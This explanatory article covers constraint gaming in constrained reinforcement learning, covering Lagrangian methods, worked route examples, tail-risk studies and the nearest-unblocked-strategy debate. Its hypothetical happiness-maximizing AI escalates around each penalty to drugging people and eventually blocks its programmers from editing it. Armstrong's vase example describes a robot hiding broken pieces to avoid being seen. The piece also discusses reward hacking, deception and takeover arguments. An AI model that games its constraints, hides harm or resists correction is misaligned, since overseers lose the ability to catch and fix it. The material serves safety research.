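# Constraint gaming: when a learning system meets its safety limits in letter but not in effect

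## What a cost constraint is and how it can be met in letter only

Constraint gaming occurs when a machine learning system stays within a safety limit but still causes the harm the limit was meant to prevent. Engineers train the system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a measured quantity that stands in for harm under a limit, but the measurement misses some of the harm. The problem occurs mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, but also wherever a learned filter screens a model's outputs.

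### Policies, rewards, episodes and costs

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot running one) acts in an environment. At each step, it receives some information about the environment's state and takes an action, and the environment changes. The agent then receives a reward, a number that scores the current state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. One run through the task is called an episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's guide to the field's key concepts, also uses "trajectory" and "rollout" for an episode.

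The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount that shrinks later rewards. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so the same policy may earn different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce.

A cost is a second number that the agent receives alongside the reward and that stands in for harm. A rule called the cost function assigns it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses a very simple example. An agent walks through a small maze, earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.01 for every step, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside marked cells. The cost budget is 5, so a good policy may cross a few marked cells but cannot stay in them for long.

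The usual reason for keeping the cost separate, instead of subtracting a large penalty from the reward, is that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that loses 100 points for a collision. If colliding lets the robot earn more than 100 points elsewhere, it is still the best policy. With a separate cost that has its own limit, the designer doesn't have to guess in advance how to weigh collisions against reward.

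### The constrained problem and its price

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on what came before. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost the problem reads:

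maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected return, C(π) is its expected total cost over an episode, and d is the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the motivating example of a factory robot arm that could hurt people working near it. The paper describes the constraints as restricting the set of allowable policies. From that set, the learner chooses the one with the highest expected return.

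Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can respect it while a few of its episodes go very badly. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce this risk. A limit on an average is also weaker than a ban on ever entering some state, for which engineers use safety filters, components that check each proposed action before it runs.

A common way of solving the problem is to fold the cost into the reward after all, but at a price that training adjusts. Define the Lagrangian:

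L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ can be any number from zero upwards. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so a positive λ cannot lower L, and the smallest value of L is the plain return R(π), reached at λ = 0. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and L falls without limit as λ grows. If we score each policy by its worst case, the smallest L over all allowed λ, every over-budget policy scores minus infinity and every other policy scores its own return. The policy with the highest score is therefore the solution of the constrained problem.

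Swapping the order and fixing λ first makes the problem easier to solve. The term λd then doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves an ordinary task with reward r − λc at each step, where r is the step's reward and c its cost. Any standard learning method can handle that task. The swap is valid only if both orders give the same answer, that is, if there is no duality gap. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that this holds for CMDPs under suitable conditions.

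It remains to find the right λ. Girstl and colleagues update it at the end of every episode, with a small step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (episode cost − d))

When an episode costs more than the budget, λ rises and each unit of cost weighs more heavily in later training. When an episode costs less than the budget, λ falls and the reward counts for relatively more. At λ = 0, the cost has no influence. Bista calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation" and warns that the policy stays over budget if λ changes too slowly and becomes needlessly conservative if it changes too fast.

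Nothing in this procedure checks the cost function. The price responds to measured cost alone.

### Two sets of behaviour

The intended constraint is the harm that the designers want to prevent. The specified constraint is the cost function, sensor or classifier, together with its limit, that training enforces. The intended constraint defines which behaviours are safe, and the specified constraint defines which behaviours pass.

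Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, formalize this for language models. A model produces N candidate responses, a learned safety model rejects those that score below a threshold, and a learned reward model picks the highest-scoring response from the rest. They divide the accepted responses into those that are truly safe and those that are not, and call it "safety hacking" when the procedure returns an unsafe one. Their constraint applies to each response separately, while a CMDP's applies to an average over episodes, but this division works the same way in both.

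Let S be the set of behaviours that are truly safe and P the set that pass the constraint. An ideal optimizer finds the behaviour in P with the highest return, and constraint gaming occurs when that behaviour is outside S. Real training is seldom ideal, but a system that settles on a lower-return behaviour in P and outside S is gaming its constraint just as much.

The two sets can also differ in the other direction, when a safe behaviour does not pass. This error lowers performance but does not directly hurt anyone. I leave it aside from here on because the optimizer cannot exploit it.

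### A delivery robot with three routes

In this invented example, a robot carries parcels from a depot to a shop by one of three routes. The town wants no near misses with pedestrians, so it has put cameras in the market square, where it expected trouble. The cost is the number of near misses the cameras record, and the budget is zero.

| Route | Return per trip | Actual near misses | Near misses counted |
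|---|---|---|---|
| Market square | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| School lane | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Canal path | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Without a constraint the answer is the market square, with a return of 10 and four near misses a trip.

With the constraint added, the passing set P contains the school lane and the canal path, but the truly safe set S contains only the canal path. The school lane has the higher reward, 9 against 7, so it is the solution even though it lies outside S.

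The Lagrangian method moves the robot to the lane in two updates, assuming for simplicity that the robot switches at once to whichever route is worth most. Start with λ = 0 and a step size of 0.05. The robot takes the square, the cameras count 4 near misses, and λ rises by 0.05 × 4 to 0.2. The square is now worth 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2, which is still more than the lane's 9. After another trip, λ is 0.4 and the square is worth 8.4, so the robot moves to the lane. The cameras count no near misses there, so the episode cost equals the budget and λ stops changing. The training looks successful by every number available to the town, because counted near misses have fallen from 4 to 0 and return has fallen by only 1 point. But actual near misses have risen from 4 to 5.

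If the lane had cameras too, λ would have kept rising. At λ = 0.8, the square is worth 6.8, the lane 5 and the canal path 7, so the robot takes the canal path. The algorithm, robot and budget are the same in both cases.

A blind spot does not always cause harm, though. If the school lane gave a reward of 6 instead of 9, the robot would end up on the canal path even with no cameras in the lane, because the best behaviour that passes would be a safe one. A blind spot causes harm when an unsafe behaviour that passes earns more reward than the best safe one. I expect this to happen fairly often in practice, since precautions tend to take time and skipping them is faster, but that is a guess about typical tasks and does not follow from the mathematics.

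### Violation, reward hacking and deception

Constraint violation means breaking the constraint as specified. The robot's two trips across the square were violations, and they showed up in the cost record at once. Most constrained learning methods aim to control this kind of failure. Achiam and colleagues, for instance, prove an upper bound on how far any single update of their method can push the expected cost past its limit. The bound applies to the cost function as written, so a policy that sends every trip down the school lane satisfies it.

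In reward hacking, the faulty part is the reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a clear example. A robot works on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, and a sensor supplies its reward by counting the cells that do not look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor scores both the same. Osei first compared two hand-written policies over 20 layouts. The policy that always covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while the one that always delivers it averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. Osei then trained a network on the sensor's reward in one fixed layout, and it covered two patches and delivered none.

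To correct this, Osei added a cost that applies whenever the robot covers dirt or ends an episode still holding some. The retrained robot, which also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. It finished with a third unit in its grip, so one of the two exploits survived in a small way. In this environment the sensor's total always exactly equals the true total plus the cost, because Osei knew both exploits and wrote a term for each. The constraint was therefore sound, although the reward was not. The delivery robot has a sound reward, since the town does want its parcels delivered quickly, but a flawed constraint.

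*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction from the reward side, showing that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack a faulty reward. It assumes that any constraints are well specified, whereas constraint gaming can occur when they are not.

The line between reward hacking and constraint gaming is not sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment lacks a restriction the designers had taken for granted, and acknowledges that the categories overlap. With a Lagrangian, the learner receives only the combined number r − λc, so it cannot tell a mistake in c from a mistake in r. The distinction depends on where the designers went wrong. I think it is still worth keeping, because the two kinds of mistake are fixed in different places,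 and because people tend to rely on a constraint to hold when the reward is wrong.

Deliberate deception requires much more than either, because the system would have to represent the difference between counted harm and actual harm and hide it from its overseers. The delivery robot has no representation of cameras; three numbers and a rule for picking the largest are enough to reproduce everything it does. Gaming does not require intent, and Wachi and colleagues' definition depends only on which set the output falls in. *AI Finds A Way* likewise describes reward hacking as often just the agent optimizing the objective exactly as specified.

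A deceptive system could also game its constraint, and its route would look the same on a map. But it and the simple learner might behave differently if the town announced a new camera in the school lane. A robot that reasons about cameras could change its route on hearing the news, whereas the simple learner would change only after the camera had counted some near misses.

### Four views and three questions

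People who work on this problem disagree about what to do with the gap between the two sets. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that forbidding a harmful strategy tends to lead a system to the most similar strategy that is still permitted, and *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues the same for rewards with added constraints. Supporters of constrained learning think designers can find the gaps and repair the cost function. Control engineers put more trust in safety filters, which are meant to keep a system out of its forbidden states whatever controller proposes the actions. Others expect some error in every constraint and would limit the optimization itself, so that behaviour stays close to a reference distribution.

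Much of the disagreement is over questions that evidence can help answer: whether trained systems find the gaps in their constraints, whether stronger optimization turns a small error in a constraint into a large one, and whether the guarantees of safe control hold when the objective pushes against them.

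## The case that blocking one bad strategy leads to the next

In the delivery example, one more camera was enough to put the robot on the canal path because the town had only three routes. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is about tasks where nobody can list all the possible strategies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist known for his warnings about advanced AI, made the argument in an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. He argues that if developers add a penalty each time a system does something bad, the problem will come back whenever the system becomes more capable.

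### Patching a happiness maximizer

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as a score over the states of people's brains. At first the AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers like this and give it more computing power. As it comes to understand the world better, it can consider more plans, and one of the new ones is to give people heroin.

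The story then assumes a lot of good luck. The programmers see the AI's plan before it acts, they can edit its goals, and it doesn't deceive them. They subtract 100 points from the AI's utility (the number it tries to maximize) whenever it gives people heroin. The table shows what happens next.

| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
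| The AI giving people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Building a separate machine to give people heroin |
| Any machine forcibly giving people heroin | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
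| The AI persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the garbage again |

Each new plan keeps what made the last one score well and changes the detail that was penalized. The drug changes first, then who administers it, then whether the recipient agrees. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the next plan never triggers it. Penalizing a wider category of plans helps, but it also blocks things the programmers want to allow. For example, if they ban involuntary treatment with drugs that produce happiness, they have to take care not to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.

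The last patch seems to work. The AI then becomes capable enough to stop anyone from editing it, and it finds a plan that none of the penalties cover. It can alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and then look after the twitching bodies.

Yudkowsky grants that this might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and hid nothing from them, but he wouldn't want to rely on that. Each gap only makes some work for the programmers while they can still patch it, and the disaster comes from a gap that opens after they have lost that ability.

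### The loop in general terms

In round i, the AI maximizes a utility function U_i and finds an optimum X_i that people consider unacceptable. They add a penalty P_i to exclude it, which gives a new utility function U_{i+1}. The best available option is now acceptable, and the system seems to work. Then more options become available, and the best option under U_{i+1} becomes X_{i+1}, which is very similar to X_i but just different enough to avoid P_i.

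The programmers' penalties work only if they cover every unsafe option available to the AI that scores higher than its best safe option, because a single one they miss would still win. Each patch removes some of these unsafe options, but more can appear as the AI becomes able to think of and carry out new ones. The AI can also discover a better safe option, which can reduce the number of unsafe options that outscore it. That doesn't happen in Yudkowsky's story, and for a goal like brain-state happiness it's hard to think of a safe option that would score higher than the drugs.

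Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* why the option a constraint misses is likely to resemble the one it forbids. The system attempted the forbidden behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too. Whether they are also harmful depends on where the harm came from. Heroin raises the happiness score through the same effect on the brain that makes it harmful, so a substitute that scores as well tends to be harmful too. If the harm was a side effect of one particular strategy, the next-best strategy may be harmless.

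The strategy that replaces a blocked one is not always similar to it. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training with penalties for bad actions, warns against penalizing unproductive steps, because a system can avoid them most easily by taking no steps at all. When every attempt at the task fails, the penalty is often the only signal the system can learn from, so it learns to stop acting, which the paper calls the "inaction trap".

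### When patching works

Yudkowsky expects the loop only when the system is searching for ways to reach some result, the domain is too rich for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbouring strategies, and there is no exact definition of what people value.

Search is easy to find in present-day systems. A consequentialist (a system that picks actions for their consequences) meets the condition, but so does any process that moves on to a similar option when its first choice is blocked. Reinforcement learning does this during training, even if the resulting policy does no planning, as with the delivery robot. The condition is less certain to hold after training, because a policy that only repeats habits from training may have no way to look for a substitute when one of them is blocked.

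Researchers disagree about how much future systems will search. Against those who draw more optimistic conclusions from language models, *Foom & Doom 2* argues that, without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will be of a different type from today's and will pursue its goals ruthlessly. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, applies a similar idea to deception in *Deep deceptiveness*. In his view, it is a fact about the world that deceiving people would advance the system's objectives, and a system that is good at using advantageous facts will use this one too. If so, training against each sign of deception leaves the reason for deception in place.

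Yudkowsky uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a domain that isn't rich. Suppose the programmers forbid a program to play in the centre. It will probably choose a corner next, because a corner lies on three of the eight winning lines, compared with four for the centre and two for an edge square. This move to the nearest alternative does no harm, because playing a corner doesn't recreate the forbidden move in another form. The ban covers exactly what the programmers intended, which they can confirm by checking all nine squares, so one patch permanently empties the set B.

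Most real tasks are far too big to check in this way. If a harm depended on just 20 yes-or-no features of a situation, there would be 1,048,576 situations to classify. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* reports a formal version of this difficulty. Under the assumptions of its proof, the amount of communication needed to convey an objective grows in proportion to the number of distinguishable states the objective might depend on, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. In complex environments, that number is often exponential. Patching could still work in some large domains, since a harm that depends on one visible feature needs only one rule.

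There is also evidence that patches work in small domains. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023), researchers reduced the reward for undesirable behaviour in the video game Snake. The behaviour became about 93% less frequent, and the harshest settings lowered average reward by about 1.5%. The 93% figure covers only the targeted behaviour, so it would miss a harmful substitute, though Snake leaves little room for one.

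Chess allows a great many strategies, and human players often can't identify the winning move. Chess programs still don't need endless patches, because they have an exact test for which final positions count as wins. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary early program that plays badly and, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge.

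Most things that people care about can't be defined as simply and exactly as checkmate. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated to describe in chemical terms. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate this complexity because their own minds simplify it for them. "Do X, but not in some weird, worthless way" feels like an easy instruction, and a system that keeps finding weird, worthless ways seems perverse. That instruction would be enough if the system already had the full human concept of "worthless", but a few patches or a set of labelled examples are unlikely to supply it.

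A constraint only needs to cover one kind of harm, though, not all of human values, and some harms can be tested for almost as exactly as checkmate. *RLVP* recommends penalizing only specific actions that a machine can verify, such as running a destructive command or making a call before its precondition holds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a hard constraint sometimes removes an exploit more directly than regularization, which discourages large changes in general. Patches therefore look reasonable for harms that can be clearly defined, but it is harder to say how many serious harms can be. Even "destructive command" becomes hard to define once a system can write a script that deletes the same files.

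### The letter of the law

People sometimes behave like the AI in the story. Yudkowsky observes that when lawmakers ban a profitable strategy, and businesses expect no legal or social penalty for obeying only the letter of the law, they very often switch to a similar strategy that barely escapes the ban. Designer drugs are an example. After a government bans a compound, chemists start selling a slightly different molecule with much the same effect.

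He admits that people are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms, and offers the comparison as a sign that the argument applies to at least some real agents. It does show that, and the chemists don't have to resent the law to behave as they do. But the analogy covers only people who are already looking for a way around the rule. Many people obey a law because they agree with its purpose, or because they don't want to be the kind of person who exploits it. The analogy therefore doesn't show which of these groups an AI would resemble.

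The chemists' example does show that understanding a rule is not enough to make someone follow its purpose. The chemists know what the ban is for, and their business depends on knowing it. An AI could likewise fully understand what its programmers meant by a penalty and still respond only to what they wrote.

### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky below the article. He found the concern basically sensible, but took it as an argument against building an AI to pursue an explicitly defined goal. He thought a design with this flaw would probably be unworkable for many other reasons too. He doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize something while excluding some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to spend their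 time on workable designs, or on designs that fail for subtle reasons. He argued that if you can't explicitly define what you want, you have to build something that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything.

Yudkowsky also had trouble locating a disagreement. His best guess was that he and Christiano differed over whether the advanced agents that matter will be consequentialists, or will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He expected Christiano to say that approval agents, which choose the action a human overseer would rate most highly, are an exception, but he was willing to bet that they would not be one once someone worked out their design in detail. This could happen, for example, because the agent has to predict its overseer's ratings. Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating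 is itself a maximization, and it favours actions whose predicted ratings are too high.

Practice has gone partly against Christiano on the narrower question of what people will build. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, describes an agent that drifts into searching too often, since extra searches occasionally help and rarely lower its other scores. The remedy is a penalty on wasted searches. The paper turns the nearest unblocked strategy argument into a routine design rule by advising designers to check, for each part of the reward, which bad behaviour would be rewarded if that part were missing, since a model tends to discover any unpenalised behaviour.

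Christiano was more nearly right about the main objective. Developers now often replace an explicit definition with a reward model, a network that learns from examples which responses people prefer. But training still maximizes the reward model's score, and developers patch the reward model too, so the cycle of exploits and patches can start again. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that maintains a list of penalties for tricks that exploit such models.

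### Learning what the patches have in common

Armstrong proposed a different use for patches: a system should treat them as examples and learn what they are all meant to prevent. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owners add the rule "don't break any white vases". On the next run it breaks a blue vase, and soon there are rules for many other kinds of vase. The robot has to do some learning anyway, since even the rule about white vases has to apply at all times, in all places and in any lighting.

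Armstrong then asks whether a system could work out a much harder rule, that it shouldn't imprison small children, from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying people who are drunk. He leaves this open, along with the worry that the system might learn "manipulate the human" instead. That could happen because each rule was added after a person saw something and objected to it. The rules therefore fit both "avoid doing harm" and "avoid being seen", and a robot that learned the second could satisfy its owners by hiding the pieces of a broken vase.

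A commenter on the post was more optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colours, so the robot would probably generalize in the right direction. Another commenter replied that this works only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people hand out reward by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward is often that it comes from the button, and a system that learns this will try to get the button pressed. That reply seems right, because a preference for simple rules helps in the vase example but can hurt when the data include the reactions of the people who supervise the system. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he did not say which parts he had given up.

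Someone else objected that the example is unfair to the people who write patches. They argued that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that the other vases don't matter, and that a system with human-level understanding should do no worse. The reply was that the colour rules only illustrate the point. Current practice has moved towards relying on this kind of understanding. In the system with the evolving list, a judge checks individual responses against each penalty. The penalties describe behaviours in words, so they can cover more cases than a rule about colours.

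Describing a behaviour in words still leaves some gaps. The instructions for that list require it to stay short. A candidate penalty counts as already covered if it rewords, broadens or narrows an existing one, and doubtful cases also count as covered. This prevents the judge from punishing one behaviour several times. But under the nearest unblocked strategy argument, we should expect slight variations on a known trick, and a variation escapes punishment if the judge reads the old penalty more narrowly than the process that edits the list. Other researchers try to learn constraints from demonstrations of good behaviour, which give the system more to generalize from than a record of complaints.

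### Lists of permitted strategies, and fewer options

Yudkowsky recommends that developers restrict an AI to conservative categories of strategies and goals that they have actively approved, instead of letting it choose anything outside some forbidden categories. Restricting it this way blocks options that nobody has thought of, which a list of forbidden strategies would allow. The difference matters more as the range of options grows.

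Restricting a system to approved categories of action makes it less useful. A happiness AI limited to files, jokes and garbage could not try an unfamiliar treatment for depression until someone had approved it, and developers often use a powerful search because it finds things they hadn't thought of. A broad category can also include harmful actions, as "talking to people" would include the heroin advertisements. The approved categories therefore have to be narrow, which makes the system even less useful.

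In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests another way to deal with the problem, which is to give AI systems motivations about actions as well as outcomes. An agent with such a motivation against lying refuses any action that involves lying, even if refusing will cause it to tell five lies later. He acknowledges that this doesn't remove the concern about nearest unblocked strategies, because an AI that also has long-term aims could look for a route to them that its prohibitions allow. He adds that the two kinds of motivation conflict, since an agent that can't break the law will have a harder time making money.

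According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many different methods, so that it can get around any particular prohibition. Developers can make that assumption less true by restricting the system's environment and capabilities. If fewer routes are available and each carries some risk of failure, a prohibition that covers most of them may be enough. In terms of the sets above, his approach would shrink A directly and bring the problem closer to tic-tac-toe. This reply seems sound for systems of limited capability, but it weakens as systems find more routes for themselves.

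The happiness story shows a gap in motivations that concern only one's own actions. An AI that checks only whether it is itself giving someone heroin could still build a machine or pay a person to do it. People who care about the harm don't look for such workarounds, and neither would an AI that had learned the same concern, but an AI that had learned only a rule about its own conduct might. The two AIs would behave alike in any test that offered no chance to delegate. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that AI systems with strange motivations can be made to refuse power over humans, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems smarter than people.

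## The case that constrained learning can repair its own constraints

Researchers who work on constrained learning accept that designers sometimes write faulty cost functions. They expect people to notice and correct the faults, and they argue that this is easier when safety is a separate limit than when it is a penalty inside the reward.

### A limit instead of a penalty

The mathematics is older than its use for safety. Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes deals with engineering systems in which one controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimizes one while keeping the others within limits. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with thousands of parameters, with a method called constrained policy optimization (CPO). In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement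 Learning* proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning. They compared several methods on the 18 simulated tasks of OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, each of which has a reward function and a separate cost function. To their surprise, CPO did worse than simpler Lagrangian methods.

Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can check before training whether a fixed penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Reward can outweigh a small penalty, as in Bista's collision example, and a large one may stop the agent from learning anything. By contrast, people can discuss a budget such as "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode" without knowing anything about the reward, and they can check whether a policy complies by counting its unsafe steps. The training procedure then finds the penalty needed to meet the budget, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

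The delivery robot shows how this helps when someone corrects a cost function. Its multiplier was 0.4 when it moved from the market square to the unwatched school lane. Suppose the town had instead fixed a penalty of 0.4 per near miss, and then put cameras in the lane. The lane would be worth 9 − 0.4 × 5 = 7, the same as the canal path, but the square would be worth 8.4. The robot would go back to the square and its four near misses, and the town would have to choose a new penalty above 0.75. With a budget of zero near misses, the multiplier would rise above 0.75 automatically, so the town would only have to add the cameras.

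Ray and colleagues argue that the methods which learn a reward from human data can also learn a cost function. They are answering critics who say that designers can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward, an objection they word as "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s helps. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads.

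### A fast route and a slow route

The field has also found a gap in its own formulation, and this one can cause harm even when the cost function is perfectly accurate. Imagine a robot with two routes. The fast route earns 10 and costs 100, and the slow route earns 6 and costs 0. The budget is 25 per trip, on average. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, then:

average reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

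average cost = 100p

The average cost stays within budget as long as p is at most 0.25. Reward rises with p, so the best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips and earns 7 on average, although each fast trip has a cost four times the budget.

With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the fast route is worth 10 − 100λ and the slow route 6, so the two are equal at λ = 0.04. Below that penalty only the fast route is optimal, and above it only the slow one, so a mixture can be optimal only at 0.04. This is also the gain in average reward from one more unit of budget. Raising the budget from 25 to 26 allows p to rise to 0.26, which increases the average reward by 0.04 to 7.04.

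Optimal policies in CMDPs often randomize like this because a fixed choice rarely uses up the budget exactly. A robot that always took the same route would have to take the slow one, earning 6 and leaving all 25 units unused. Sometimes taking a higher-cost route uses them. The amount of randomness can be small. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, under certain conditions, a policy with K limits on long-run average cost never needs to randomize in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted problems, where randomization adds at most one action per constraint. With one constraint, a single random choice is therefore enough, but that choice can decide the whole episode, as the choice of route does here.

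Whether this is constraint gaming depends on the purpose of the budget. If the cost is tyre wear, the owners care about the average, and the mixture is the right answer. If the cost is a dose of something that injures people above 25 units, the robot meets its specified constraint but breaches the intended one on a quarter of its trips. Better cameras would not help, because the cost function already records every unit.

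### How costly the worst episodes are

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines how large this problem is in trained systems by measuring the cost of each episode, not just the average. Tetteh and Fleming used simulated tasks from a public benchmark, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten with the highest costs. An average over the worst fraction of outcomes is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). A policy counted as "tail-safe" if its worst tenth averaged 25 or less.

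Their main comparison covered five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, in which a small robot moves among hazards. No policy was tail-safe, and the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The table gives the results for PointGoal1, the only task on which they ran all five, and two results from a later test on PointPush1. OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's own variant, which penalizes actions according to the worst part of their predicted costs.

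| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

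The first four policies in the table also exceed the limit on average, so reporting average cost would have exposed them. Only CPO on PointGoal1 and the two PointPush1 policies are safe on average but unsafe in the tail. All three earned very little reward: CPO's return was 2.9 on a task where three other algorithms earned about 25. The study shows that an average can hide episodes with very high cost in trained policies, but its clear examples are policies that perform too poorly to be useful. Most of the results also come from three or fewer training runs.

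### Limits on the worst episodes

Designers can repair this without leaving the CMDP framework. Ray and colleagues noted that a constraint can apply to the worst fraction of episodes instead of the average. Suppose the two-route robot must keep the average cost of its worst tenth of trips at or below 25. If p is less than 0.1, the worst tenth contains all the fast trips and some slow ones, so its average cost is 100 × p / 0.1 = 1,000p. The limit allows p = 0.025, or one fast trip in forty, and the average reward falls from 7 to 6.1. Each fast trip still costs 100, which the limit permits because it applies to the average of the worst tenth and not to each trip.

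Another repair adds the remaining budget to the state. An ordinary policy acts the same way in a given situation whether it has used none of the budget or nearly all of it. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, gives the policy a number that starts at 1 and falls by c/d at each step, where c is the step's cost and d is the budget. Once the number drops below zero, a penalty replaces the reward for the rest of the episode. This is meant to keep the total cost of practically every episode within budget. If the penalty is large enough, the two-route robot never takes the fast route. But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, which brings back some of the hand-tuning that a budget was supposed to remove.

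| A limit of 25 on | Fast trips | Average reward | Costliest trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all trips | 1 in 4 | 7 | 100 |
| The average of the worst tenth | 1 in 40 | 6.1 | 100 |
| Every trip | None | 6 | 0 |

Tetteh and Fleming tried both repairs on the navigation tasks, along with a method that pursues reward only in states from which it predicts the agent can stay safe. They kept records of 38 training runs. As they penalized cost more strongly, the return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130. They suggest the hazards may lie where the robot must go to do its task, but they did not isolate the cause.

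The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated walking robots incur a cost for moving too fast. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on the other. On HalfCheetah, it earned a return of 2,868 with no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255 with an average cost of 308. A much simpler repair, lowering SAC-Lagrangian's training budget from 25 to 10, also made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah in a single run, with a return of 1,693.

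Tetteh and Fleming think the difference depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. All of OQ-SAC's test episodes on HalfCheetah were within budget, but only 7% were on one navigation task. They caution that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so something else about the tasks could explain the pattern. If they are right, tighter limits work when the learner can find a good safe strategy, and otherwise mostly stop it from doing the task.

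These experiments also weaken the claim that nobody has to tune the trade-off. OQ-SAC used a multiplier fixed by hand for each task, from 0.06 in navigation to 30 in locomotion. In one trial of an automatic multiplier, a simulated robot scored 2,715 during training, but its final policy scored −628. Tetteh and Fleming don't claim that fixed multipliers are better in general.

### Learners that alternate

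Averages can also hide harm during training. Suppose the two-route robot can't randomize and always takes whichever route is worth more at the current price, λ. With a step size of 0.0004, a fast trip raises λ by 0.0004 × 75 = 0.03, and a slow trip lowers it by 0.0004 × 25 = 0.01. If λ starts at 0.035, the robot takes the fast route and λ rises to 0.065. Three slow trips bring it back to 0.035, and the cycle repeats. Over the four trips, the cost minus the budget is 75 − 25 − 25 − 25 = 0, so the robot meets its budget exactly on average, although the fast trip costs four times the budget and the slow trips are safer than they need to be.

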